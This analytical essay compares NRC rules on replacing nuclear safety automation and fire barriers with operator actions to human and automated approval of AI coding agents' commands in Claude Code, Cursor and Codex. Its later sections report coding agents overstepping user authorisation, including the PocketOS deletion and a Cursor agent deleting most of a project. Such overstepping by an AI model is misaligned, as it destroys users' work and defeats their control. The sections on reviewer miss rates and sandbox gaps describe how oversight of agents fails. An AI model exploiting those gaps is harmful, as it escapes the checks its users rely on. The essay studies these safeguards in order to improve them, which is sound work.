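The NRC also considered requiring plants to automate more of what operators already did. *Item B-17* describes a rough estimate from 1982, in which NRC staff assumed that automatic safety controls fail about once in 10,000 demands. They assumed that trained operators fail about once in 100 demands in the stressful early part of an emergency and once in 1,000 later. If those rates were right, relying on an operator instead of automatic controls for an early action would make failure about a hundred times more likely. The staff called the uncertainties in their analysis very large, though.

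They put the cost of more automation at $72 million and gave the issue medium priority. The NRC closed the issue in 2000 without new requirements because it judged that better training, emergency procedures and plant-specific risk studies had dealt with the concern. The NRC was much stricter with plants that removed automation than with plants that had never had it. The expense of adding equipment to an existing plant is a good reason for that difference, but safety is not, because an operator is no more reliable in a plant that never had the automatic system.

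The NRC has since dropped the phrase "unreviewed safety question" from its regulations, but its staff wrote in 2007 that the intent of the 1997 notice still applied and that plants still had to submit many changes in operator actions for approval. In 2005, the NRC revised and reissued the guidance on manual replacements for faulty automatic systems.

The single-error condition comes from ANSI's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984). The standards body now lists that edition and the 1994 edition, *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions*, as historical. The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants*, dates from 2019, and the society reaffirmed it in October 2024. It covers how plants identify, calculate, validate and track the time limits for manual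 actions.

### Screening by risk

A full review of every operator action would waste effort on changes like the one to the sampling system. In the NRC's *Proposed Approach for Reviewing Changes to Risk-Important Human Actions* (2000), researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory suggested a way to sort the changes. Sorting was becoming more necessary because, according to a 2002 draft of the NRC's *Guidance for the Review of Changes to Human Actions*, plants were increasingly proposing that people take over the functions of safety equipment as it wore out.

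The NRC published Revision 1 of *Guidance for the Review of Changes to Human Actions* (NUREG-1764) in 2007. The agency's page for the guidance, last updated in August 2026, lists no later revision. When a plant submits risk calculations with its request, the screening has four steps.

Reviewers first look at the whole change, including any new equipment. They compare the plant's core damage frequency, the expected number of core-damaging accidents per year, with and without the change, and do the same for large, early releases of radioactivity. If the increase falls in the highest of three regions, the NRC generally refuses the change. For a temporary change, reviewers also consider how long it will last.

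They then measure how much depends on the person, using two ratios:

- **Risk achievement worth** is the core damage frequency if the operator always fails, divided by the estimated frequency.
- **Fussell-Vesely importance** is the share of the estimated frequency that would disappear if the operator never failed.

Suppose a plant estimates 2 core-damaging accidents per 100,000 years with the change in place. The estimate would be 6 if the operator always failed and 1.9 if the operator never failed. The risk achievement worth is 6 ÷ 2 = 3, and the Fussell-Vesely importance is (2 − 1.9) ÷ 2 = 0.05, or 5 percent. One measure can be high while the other is low. A plant that is too optimistic about its operators will get a low Fussell-Vesely importance because it expects their errors to add little risk. That optimism cannot lower the risk achievement worth, which is calculated as if they always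 fail.

In the third step, reviewers adjust the result for things the calculation leaves out, such as how well the design supports the operator's task. In the last step, they combine the results of the earlier steps to choose a high, medium or low level of review. For a low-risk action, the NRC mostly checks that the risk is low. A medium-risk action gets a moderate review of the displays and controls, procedures and training, and reviewers check that operators can perform the action. A high-risk action gets a detailed review, which also covers staffing, past operating experience and how the plant will monitor performance over the years.

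The NRC wrote that it generally did not want high-risk operator actions but that plants already had some, such as the switchover in pressurized-water reactors. Salem had trouble with this task. The agency does not base its final decision on the numbers alone, which is sensible because estimates of human error are so uncertain.

### Operators in place of fire barriers

The largest dispute over replacing equipment with people concerned fire protection. On 22 March 1975, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to the material around some cables. The fire burned for seven hours and destroyed more than 1,600 cables, over 600 of them related to safety, according to *Comments of Nuclear Information and Resource Service on Fire Protection Program* (2005). NIRS is an advocacy group that opposed a rule the NRC later proposed. The plant had backup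 safety systems, but their cables ran too close to those of the main systems, so the fire damaged both.

Operators saved the reactors by improvising with alternative switches, remote controls and temporary wiring, and by working equipment by hand. The NRC's investigators recommended separating the cables and adding barriers and sprinklers so that the next crew would not need to improvise. As NIRS pointed out, they did not recommend more reliance on operators.

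The NRC turned this advice into a regulation in 1980. It applied to plants licensed before 1979, and the NRC wrote similar requirements into the licenses of newer ones. Where cables for both a main and a backup shutdown system ran through the same fire area, the plant had to protect one set in one of three ways:

- a barrier that could withstand fire for three hours
- more than 20 feet of space with nothing combustible in it, plus fire detectors and automatic fire suppression such as sprinklers
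- a one-hour barrier, plus fire detectors and automatic fire suppression.

A plant that could not comply could apply for an exemption, and the NRC granted a large number of them.

Many plants chose a fire barrier material called Thermo-Lag. In the early 1990s the NRC determined that it would not withstand a fire for the required time, and told plants to upgrade it, replace it or comply in some other way. From 2000 onwards, inspectors found that many had not. The NRC's *Regulatory Expectations with Appendix R Paragraph III.G.2 Operator Manual Actions* (2006) reports that some plants instead relied on operators to go into the plant and work valves and other equipment by hand if a fire damaged the cables. Some had adopted this as a permanent solution to the Thermo-Lag problem without asking the NRC.

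Those plants are a clear case of control substitution. They left a failed barrier unrepaired because people could respond to the consequences. But Thermo-Lag does not explain every case. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, told the NRC in 2002 that plants had commonly relied on unapproved manual actions even before the problems with Thermo-Lag. Some plants argued that the regulation allowed these actions because it did not forbid them. NIRS said that one plant, Shearon Harris, had more than 100 such actions.

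Each manual action is another opportunity for error. If a shutdown needs ten actions and operators complete each one 99 percent of the time, all ten succeed only about 90 percent of the time, assuming the errors are unrelated. NIRS quoted an unnamed NRC source who cited a consultant's finding that multiple manual actions could make a safe shutdown unacceptably unlikely.

### The rule that nobody wanted

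The NRC decided that changing the regulation would be more efficient than making each plant repair its barriers or apply for an exemption. The NRC's *Fire Protection Program* (2005) proposed operator actions as a fourth option, but only in fire areas that also had detectors and automatic fire suppression. The plant would have to analyse the actions, train operators, keep enough of them on site and hold regular demonstrations.

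The plant would also have to show that operators had time to spare. The NRC had found no relevant data on how much was enough, so it asked a panel of experts, who recommended at least twice the time operators normally needed. If a job typically took just under 15 minutes, the plant should have at least 30.

The NRC acknowledged that replacing a fire barrier with people "can increase risk". It thought the increase might be minimal for simple actions but significant for actions that operators might be unable to carry out. It argued that operators who met its criteria, together with fire detectors and suppression, would give protection comparable to the one-hour barrier or the 20 feet of space.

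NIRS disputed that comparison. Laboratories test fire barriers in a furnace against a standard time-temperature curve, but no similar test exists for people. A barrier also works from the moment a fire starts, while an operator can help only after somebody has detected the fire, worked out what it has damaged and sent the operator to the right place. The NRC's timeline started at detection, so it left out any time the fire had burned unnoticed. NIRS added that the NRC was proposing to accept operators where barriers were missing, not to add them as another layer behind working barriers.

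These are good arguments, although the first is weaker than it looks, because Thermo-Lag had a fire rating too. NIRS itself reported that in 2005 tests another brand of barrier lasted 15 minutes instead of one hour, and 54 minutes instead of three hours. A furnace test is useful only if somebody does it properly and acts on the result. Still, a plant can test a barrier until it fails and then replace it, but it can't safely put its operators through a real fire to see how many cope.

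The industry objected for nearly opposite reasons. According to the NRC's *Response to Public Comments on the Proposed Operator Manual Actions Rule*, companies argued that they had already identified in their own studies where sprinklers were necessary, and that adding more would be expensive and could cause flooding. They said doubling the time was arbitrary because their calculations already contained cautious assumptions, and that earlier NRC guidance had allowed manual actions. One company estimated that the rule would lead to 20 exemption requests for each reactor.

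The NRC rejected most of this. The regulation listed three acceptable methods, and sending an operator was not one of them, even if the agency had sometimes failed to object. Plants did not always have to install sprinklers throughout an area, and they could take measures against flooding. The agency still wanted plants to allow extra time, but it conceded that a factor of two might be too much or too little in a particular case, and that a plant could show its existing calculations were cautious enough.

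The companies' position on sprinklers is the hardest to defend. They wanted credit for operators in areas that had neither a barrier nor automatic suppression to keep a fire small while the operators worked. An operator who was late or made a mistake there would have much less equipment to fall back on. Their argument about timing was better, since the NRC had no data to support its number.

The NRC withdrew the proposal in March 2006. Its *Fire Protection Program* (2006) explains that the rule was meant to reduce exemption requests but, judging by the industry's comments, would instead have produced many of them. NIRS and the Union of Concerned Scientists supported the withdrawal. The agency had proposed and withdrawn the rule largely to save paperwork, and had not concluded that operators were an unsafe replacement for barriers.

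Unapproved manual actions therefore remained violations. The NRC gave plants that were using them as a stopgap six months from the withdrawal to start correcting the problem and three years to finish. Plants could repair the barriers, apply for an exemption or adopt a different, risk-based set of fire rules. A plant could still use operators to deal with damage to one shutdown system if it had properly protected the other. Using operators in addition to a barrier is much easier to justify than using them to replace one.

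### Feasible and reliable actions

The NRC kept the criteria it had developed for the rule and used them to judge exemption requests. It published them in October 2007 as NUREG-1852, *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*. Under this guidance, an action is *feasible* if operators can complete it in the time available, and *reliable* if different crews can do so repeatedly, with a high success rate, as conditions vary. If operators succeed once in three attempts, the action is feasible, but they have not shown it to be reliable.

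Many of the criteria repeat the nine matters from 1997, such as procedures, training and working conditions. The plant must also show that the fire will not disable the equipment operators need, and it cannot count fire brigade members among the people available. Staff must regularly demonstrate the actions by carrying them out as fully as possible.

The NRC listed several limits of demonstrations. A plant cannot easily reproduce smoke, radiation or noise, and it cannot safely operate some equipment while the reactor is running. People also differ in strength and in how they respond to stress. The time available therefore has to be long enough to cover delays that a drill will not reveal and to let operators correct an initial mistake.

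The guidance also distinguishes *preventive* actions, which operators take as soon as they know where the fire is, without further diagnosis, from *reactive* actions, which they take after noticing that something has gone wrong and working out what to do. Reviewing an agent's requests is closer to the reactive kind, because the reviewer has to recognise which request is dangerous. A team that timed people clicking "deny" would confirm that they can block a request but learn little about whether they notice the ones they should block.

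*Post-Fire Safe Shutdown Operator Manual Actions*, one plant's 98-page analysis, uses the criteria in NUREG-1852 to evaluate the actions its operators might have to take after a fire. Meeting the criteria does not by itself make a plant compliant. The NRC also expects plants seeking an exemption to consider whether they have kept enough other protection, including fire detection and automatic suppression.

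## What people catch when Claude Code asks for approval

The NRC wanted evidence that different crews could reliably repeat an action before a plant depended on it. In August 2026, Anthropic published a similar measurement for people who approve Claude Code's commands, which found that they caught about one dangerous command in seven.

According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, Claude Code could at first read files freely but needed approval to write files, run shell commands or use the network. Anthropic thought this would work because the typical user was a developer who could read a command and judge its risk. It did not expect that of the office workers who use Claude Cowork, a related agent, so Cowork's code ran in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can reach only the folders the user shares with it.

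That contrast suggests that Anthropic substituted human review for the boundary in Claude Code, which the default settings alone could not establish. Anthropic built the boundary only where it doubted the reviewer. The evidence is not conclusive, because the account was written after the decision and a coding agent also needs wider access to be useful. Users developed approval fatigue within weeks, and Anthropic then added the optional sandbox, which cut prompts by 84 percent.

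### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment for which the company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

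Anthropic also ran the same commands past the automated reviewer that replaces approval prompts in Claude Code's auto mode.

| Who caught the command | Commands | Share of 1,053 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testers | 143 | 13.6% |
| Automated reviewer | 937 | 89% |
| Automated reviewer but not the tester | 800 | 76% |
| Tester but not the automated reviewer | 6 | 0.6% |

The testers and the automated reviewer judged the same commands, so the gap cannot be due to one side having an easier set. The testers caught very little that the automated reviewer missed, and both missed 110 commands.

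Testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation, but testers who click quickly may also get through more prompts, so those who reached 50 may have been more careless from the start.

Fatigue also explains less of the overall result than the decline suggests. Testers missed about 83 percent of the dangerous commands even early on, before most of them had seen many prompts. Giving people fewer prompts might therefore help but still leave them bad at catching dangerous commands.

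### What the experiment can and cannot show

The testers were not working on their own projects, which probably made them less careful. They had no customer data to lose, and they could not know the environment as well as a developer knows a system after maintaining it for years. A command that deletes a folder looks more alarming to someone who remembers what is in it.

Other features of the design should have made the testers' job easier. The testers knew they were being evaluated, and the command was plainly dangerous. Dangerous commands in real use, such as the PocketOS deletion, can be much harder to recognise.

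It is also unclear how well the testers could read shell commands. Anthropic calls them professional testers in its article but developers in the chart caption. If many of them seldom used a command line, the result is weaker evidence about Claude Code's ordinary users.

A catch rate also does not measure how often a reviewer blocks safe commands, and someone who denied every request would catch every dangerous one. Anthropic did not report how many safe commands the testers or the automated reviewer blocked in this experiment. Its earlier tests suggest that the automated reviewer blocks few of them, so indiscriminate blocking probably does not explain the 89 percent catch rate.

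Anthropic had a commercial interest in the outcome, because it was about to make auto mode the default. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) nevertheless accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it would still have let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands.

The 13.6 percent rate may not apply to other teams, but it would have to be much higher before approval prompts looked like a good substitute for an automated limit. If developers working on their own projects caught four times as many dangerous commands as these testers, they would still miss nearly half.

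### Why people did better in other experiments

People have caught far more in two smaller studies. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who decided on each action separately blocked 59.6 percent of this overreach and let through 94 percent of the actions the task required.

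How often they blocked the assistant depended heavily on the action. Thirty of the 34 let it phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but few people would mind. Twelve, about a third, let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, even though their task did not call for this and the prompt described the deletion in plain language. Twelve let it read private messages, and seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

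*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the content of the approval prompt matters. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

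Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four designs.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
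| The same facts, organised around the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Reorganising that information in the last step may also have helped, but with 20 people per design, the difference could be due to chance. People also took about twice as long with the better designs as with the plain description. At 33 seconds each, 50 prompts would take nearly half an hour, which would give a developer a strong reason to stop reading them.

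These results are compatible with Anthropic's. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers only had to judge requests, and half the requests were unsafe. In Yan's study, more than a third of the actions were out of bounds. Anthropic's testers were trying to finish a coding task and saw one dangerous command among otherwise routine prompts, which is much closer to how people use an agent. Rare failures are also harder to notice, as the NTSB pointed out after the Uber crash. The smaller studies roughly measure how well people can judge requests when that is their main task, while Anthropic's experiment comes closer to measuring how well they judge requests that interrupt other work.

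Yan also let another group of 35 people set automated limits in advance. For each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, they chose whether the assistant could always do it, had to ask, or could never do it. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and "never" for 16. The "never" rules blocked all 31 of the unrequested actions they covered. The "ask" rules produced 199 prompts about unrequested actions, and participants approved 133.

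Choosing "ask" made sense because a ban on spending would also have stopped the assistant from booking the airport ride the user wanted. But a ban would have blocked the overreach every time, while the participants blocked a third of it when asked. They also approved a larger share of these actions than the people who had no rules and saw every action. Writing the rules may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan did not test that explanation. The groups also differed in other ways, and some of the people who wrote rules joined after random assignment had ended.

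### What an approval rate leaves out

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August figures. In March the company had put the rate at 93 percent. It takes the high rate as a sign that many people click through without thinking, though it acknowledges that most of the commands are probably safe.

The approval rate alone cannot separate those explanations because it doesn't show which requests a reviewer refuses. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of commands, almost the same as someone who approved everything without looking. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked only 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff in tests. It is more permissive than people are with ordinary work, yet it caught far more of the dangerous commands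 in the August experiment.

Records of code review have the same gap. *Who Approved This?* (2026) examined a fintech startup that began requiring someone other than the author to approve each proposed code change. Reviewers then requested alterations to 5.2 percent of changes, up from 2.7 percent, so some of them were certainly objecting. But one engineer said that in a typical approval, an agent read the code and a person checked the agent's findings before deciding. The platform recorded all of this as one approval, just as it would have recorded a careless click.

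People reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code shows them but only 3 percent of its requests for individual actions, probably in part because plans give them more information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that plans and previews of file changes give users the most information. Most approval prompts instead show a raw command on a single line, which gives them the least. A plan is also easier to compare with what the user wanted, because it describes the work in the same terms as the original request.

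The 39 percent figure is good evidence that people read plans, but weaker evidence that they catch dangerous ones, since users may reject a plan because they prefer a different design or a smaller change. Reviewing a plan also can't catch an action the agent decides on later. The PocketOS deletion was a response to a problem that came up during the work, so a plan written beforehand would probably not have mentioned it.

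### How users get rid of the prompts

Many users avoid some of the prompts altogether. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of people actively using Claude Code from the command line had written at least one rule allowing some shell commands to run without approval, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

Such a rule can be harmless if it covers only a program that formats code. Anthropic reports that 5 percent allow any shell command, and another 43 percent have rules for interpreters such as Python, which run code written in a particular language. It is unclear from Anthropic's wording whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who wrote a rule. A rule that allows every Python command is almost as broad in practice as permission to run anything, because a Python program can delete files, read passwords or send data over the network.

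Sixty-two percent of users had either chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command or used the mode that bypasses permission checks. A quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode. These figures don't measure how much harm followed, and some of these users may have been working in an isolated environment where bypassing the prompts is reasonable.

For everyone else, the agent ends up with neither a sandbox nor human review. The designer left the sandbox off by default and relied on a person to approve commands instead, and the user then turned off approval. Neither decision seems reckless to the person making it, because the designer included an approval prompt and the user has already approved hundreds of safe commands.

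### Reviewers in 290 reports of damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 described actual harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 identified a weakness without showing that it had caused damage. Of the harm and attack cases with a known outcome, 40 percent were unrecoverable.

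Problems with human review were a contributing cause in 105 of the reports. In 80 of them, the user let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, a prompt showed too little for the user to make an informed decision, and a few reports involved both problems. In one case, the agent asked to run a Python setup script, a routine step when installing software, but approving the request also meant approving whatever code the script contained.

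The two problems need different remedies. A clearer prompt won't help a user who has switched prompts off, and even a user who reads every prompt can approve a harmful script if the prompt shows only the script's name.

Prompts also led some users to remove automated limits. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated requests to rerun failed commands outside the sandbox lead people to disable it altogether. One Cursor user turned off a deletion safeguard so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project.

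Public reports are a poor basis for estimating how often any of this happens, because people seldom post about an approval prompt that worked and may be more likely to post about a spectacular loss than a minor one. The 105 reports also don't show that review was worse than the other safeguards, since automated limits often failed too. Zhong and colleagues counted the agent's model as a cause in 168 reports and the software around it, including its blocking rules and sandboxes, in 218.

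They propose moving the review to a point where people have more to look at, and built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user has seen the results. On 112 routine tasks, the agent succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions for the user. In 11 further tasks with hidden side effects, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. This combines human review with an automated limit, because the original files stay intact if the user is slow or distracted. Holding back changes can't undo a password leak, though, so the system still has to ask before an agent reads sensitive files.

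### What developers say about their own reviewing

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Their most common safeguard, used by 63 percent, was requiring approval or a warning before risky actions. Yet 64 percent said they often approved at least one type of action without looking at it closely. The share ranged from 21 percent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 percent for using the internet and outside services.

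Developers who review code carefully may not be much more careful with approval prompts. Among those who closely reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others. The difference is small enough to be chance. A code change stays on the screen, and developers can read it line by line, but to judge a prompt they have to predict the effects of an action that has not happened yet.

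Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Awareness probably doesn't cause carelessness, but a team that relies on training people about the risks should not assume that they will read the prompts more closely as a result.

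Developers who gave their agents more independence tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. Approval prompts may therefore get the least attention from developers whose agents are most independent.

All of this evidence is self-reported, and a quick approval can be sensible for a familiar, low-risk command. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, found a somewhat more careful group. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered survey questions about permissions, 47.7 percent said they read prompts carefully, 33.6 percent said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6 percent said they approved by default. Three quarters said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

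The interviews help explain the decline. One practitioner worried about permissions at first, then noticed that the requests were all similar and "stopped caring". Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool. Salerno and colleagues warn toolmakers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because people may be tired or in a hurry. A product that turned those approvals into a permanent rule would keep allowing actions that the user had approved in haste.

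Some people supervise agents by watching them work and interrupting when something goes wrong, instead of approving each action. According to Anthropic usage data reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users do so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in 9 percent of the agent's turns compared with 5 percent for new users.

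People who watch and interrupt an agent may pay less attention to its approval prompts because they expect to catch problems later. Wu and colleagues proposed this as a hypothesis for future research, and their survey did not test it. The usage data fit the hypothesis but do not establish it, since they compare new users with experienced ones and do not show how closely anyone read a prompt.

Interrupting an agent is a poor replacement for checking its actions beforehand when the harm is quick. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65 percent of developers had stepped in because an agent misunderstood the task, but only 34 percent because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers who skimmed a long task missed important details and let subtle errors through. A person also has to notice a problem before they can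 interrupt it, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

### Letting a model approve instead

Anthropic responded to approval fatigue by replacing the human reviewer with an automated one for most actions. This auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, and Anthropic extended it to most of its Claude apps in late October. If the automated reviewer blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. While auto mode is on, Claude Code also ignores allow rules broad enough to let it run any code, which many users had added.

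Cursor also moved to an automated reviewer, which is now the default for new users. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it blocks about 4 percent of the actions it examines and that about 7 percent of conversations include at least one interruption. These figures show that the reviewer interrupts people less than constant prompts would, but not how many dangerous actions it lets through.

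Anthropic did publish miss rates in March 2026. It tested its automated reviewer on three sets of actions:

- **Ordinary work.** It wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 actions by Anthropic's staff.
- **Invented data leaks.** It missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 attempts to send out sensitive information.
- **Real overeager actions.** It missed 17 percent of 52 cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised.

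The last result is the most relevant to an accident like PocketOS's, but it is also the least precise. The automated reviewer missed about nine of 52 actions (17 percent), so its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. The set also included actions that an employee had denied at the time, so some of the nine may have been mistakes that a person did catch. The result therefore cannot show that the automated reviewer is better than an attentive human.

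In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the automated reviewer identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. The user can judge this better because they know what they meant. For example, someone who asked an agent to tidy up a code change knows whether they also wanted it to overwrite the history.

Anthropic later compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

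This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Auto mode was still optional, so the people who chose it may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so differences in flagging could produce the gap. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, six of them with serious harm, and the safety systems flag all six. If they flag 100 manual sessions in total but 250 auto mode sessions, the rates will be 6 percent and 2.4 percent, although the two modes are equally safe. The real numbers may be very different, but Anthropic did not publish the totals needed to rule this out.

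The company also commissioned prompt injection tests, in which all 720 attacks against each of its three newest models failed in auto mode. The models themselves seem to account for most of this result, because on average only 0.09 percent of attacks succeeded against them without a reviewer. Willison wanted more independent confirmation before believing that Anthropic had solved the problem.

The evidence therefore supports replacing human approval with the automated reviewer for people who were clicking through prompts or had turned them off. For those users, the automated reviewer meets NIST's condition for a compensating control because it gives at least comparable protection to the review they were actually providing. The evidence does not show that it matches careful review. In March, Anthropic called the change "arguably a regression" for anyone who examines every action closely. The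 automated reviewer is also not a substitute for a sandbox or a narrow credential. In describing its defenses, Anthropic accepts that any probabilistic safeguard will miss something and recommends using several that overlap.

In August, Anthropic still advised users to review Claude's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. This advice seems at odds with the August experiment, in which people caught 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. It makes more sense if it means review in which someone who knows the system sets aside time for a few important changes and can see what each one will do. Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that such conditions help, but even with their best design, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. The August experiment did not test that kind of review, so a team that follows Anthropic's advice still has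 to find out how much its own reviewers catch.

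## Which limits an approval lifts in coding agents

A mistaken approval does more harm in some products than in others. If an agent works inside a sandbox, a command the user should have refused can reach only what the sandbox allows, unless approving the command also lets it run outside the sandbox. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex combine approval prompts with limits in different ways, so what an approval permits can differ greatly between them.

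### Two sets of defaults

Codex runs commands in a sandbox from the start. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands on a developer's own computer can write only to the workspace (the current folder and temporary folders) and have no network access. Codex asks before it edits a file elsewhere or runs a command that needs the network. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes two separate controls: the sandbox sets a boundary, and the approval policy determines when Codex must ask before crossing it.

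Claude Code starts without a sandbox. Auto mode is now the default on individual and team plans. But sessions on Enterprise plans or through the major cloud providers start in Manual mode, where a person approves most edits and commands, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Large companies are therefore among the customers who still rely on human approval by default.

A user who turns on Claude Code's sandbox gets limits on writing files similar to those in Codex. The sandbox covers only shell commands, though, and Claude's built-in tools for reading and editing files follow permission rules instead. By default, sandboxed commands can read almost every file on the computer, including files that hold passwords. If the sandbox cannot start, for example because a required program is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it by default.

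The table compares the two products when a person answers the prompts. The details for Codex date from mid-2026 and those for Claude Code from September and October. A guide by Mintlify, a documentation company, is the source for the option to approve a Codex action for a whole session. The other details come from the two vendors.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sandbox at the start | Off | On |
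| What the sandbox restricts | Shell commands can write to the project, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds. New network hosts need approval. | Commands can write to the workspace and have no network access. |
| What one approval permits | One edit or command. With the sandbox off, the command has the user's full access. With it on, the user can approve a new host or a retry outside the sandbox. | One action beyond the boundary, such as an edit outside the workspace or a command outside the sandbox. |
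| How long it can last | Once. The user can extend file edits to the end of the session and save shell commands for the repository. Hosts last for the session or longer. | Once, for the session, or for later runs through a saved rule. |
| Hard limits that survive it | Deny rules and administrators' settings. | Forbidden-command rules and administrators' requirements. |

### Where a reviewer makes isolation optional

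Anthropic's guide to common setups, which lists how much isolation each one needs, contains some of the clearest evidence in either product of one safeguard replacing another. An agent that runs unattended with permission checks skipped must be in a container, a virtual machine or a similar boundary. For a user who reviews every action, the isolation needed is "None", and Anthropic suggests this setup for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. Auto mode does not require isolation either, although Anthropic notes that a sandbox or container would add protection.

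The guide requires a limit unless somebody is checking, in which case the limit is optional. This is one of the three kinds of evidence that can establish that review has replaced another safeguard. The guide is advice to users and does not prove why Anthropic left the sandbox off. But its advice is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own August experiment, in which people approving commands by hand caught about one dangerous command in seven. Someone working on unfamiliar code needs a boundary more than most, because they are less likely to recognise a command that does not belong.

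OpenAI sets stricter terms for its own staff. According to *Running Codex safely*, the company requires Codex to stay inside the sandbox and sends approval requests to an automated reviewer. Its network policy allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Approval therefore applies only to uncertain cases, and a mistaken approval still leaves the sandbox in place.

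### One command in both products

Suppose a developer asks an agent to summarise a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code. The agent needs network access to run `gh pr view`, which fetches the pull request from GitHub.

Codex's default sandbox blocks the connection. OpenAI's *Rules* gives this command as an example, with a rule that makes Codex ask each time before running it outside the sandbox. If the developer approves, the command gains network access and is no longer restricted in where it can write. If the developer saves the approval, Codex runs later commands that begin with the same words outside the sandbox without asking.

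With Claude Code's sandbox off, Manual mode normally asks before running a command that connects to GitHub, and an approval lets the command run with all the developer's access. With the sandbox on, the command can start without a prompt, and Claude Code asks only whether it may connect to GitHub's server. Approving the connection leaves the file restrictions in place but allows connections to that server for the rest of the session. Later commands can then connect to it for other purposes, and Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can make it possible to send data out.

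An approval in Codex gives one command broad access for a short time, while an approval in sandboxed Claude Code gives every later sandboxed command access to one more network destination. Claude Code's approach protects files better because its file restrictions never lift, but Codex's is safer against a later command that tries to leak data, because the next command starts with no network access.

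Both products also have narrower options. In auto mode with the sandbox on, Claude lists the hosts each command needs, and an approval opens them for that command only. A Codex user can turn on network access inside the sandbox and restrict it to a list of domains, so that `gh pr view` can run without leaving the sandbox.

A rule that a developer saves to avoid routine approval prompts can also let a command run outside the sandbox without the developer noticing. On a Mac, `gh` may fail a security check inside Claude Code's sandbox, and Claude may then ask to retry the command outside it. The prompt is titled "Bash command (unsandboxed)", and approving it gives the command the developer's full access. If a saved rule already allows the command, Claude Code doesn't show this prompt, because the rule approves the retry too.

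### How long an approval lasts

In Claude Code, a saved approval for a shell command lasts indefinitely in that repository, but the equivalent approval for file edits expires when the session ends. Codex saves allowed commands in the user's own rules file instead of the project's, so an approval given while working on a toy project can also apply to an important one.

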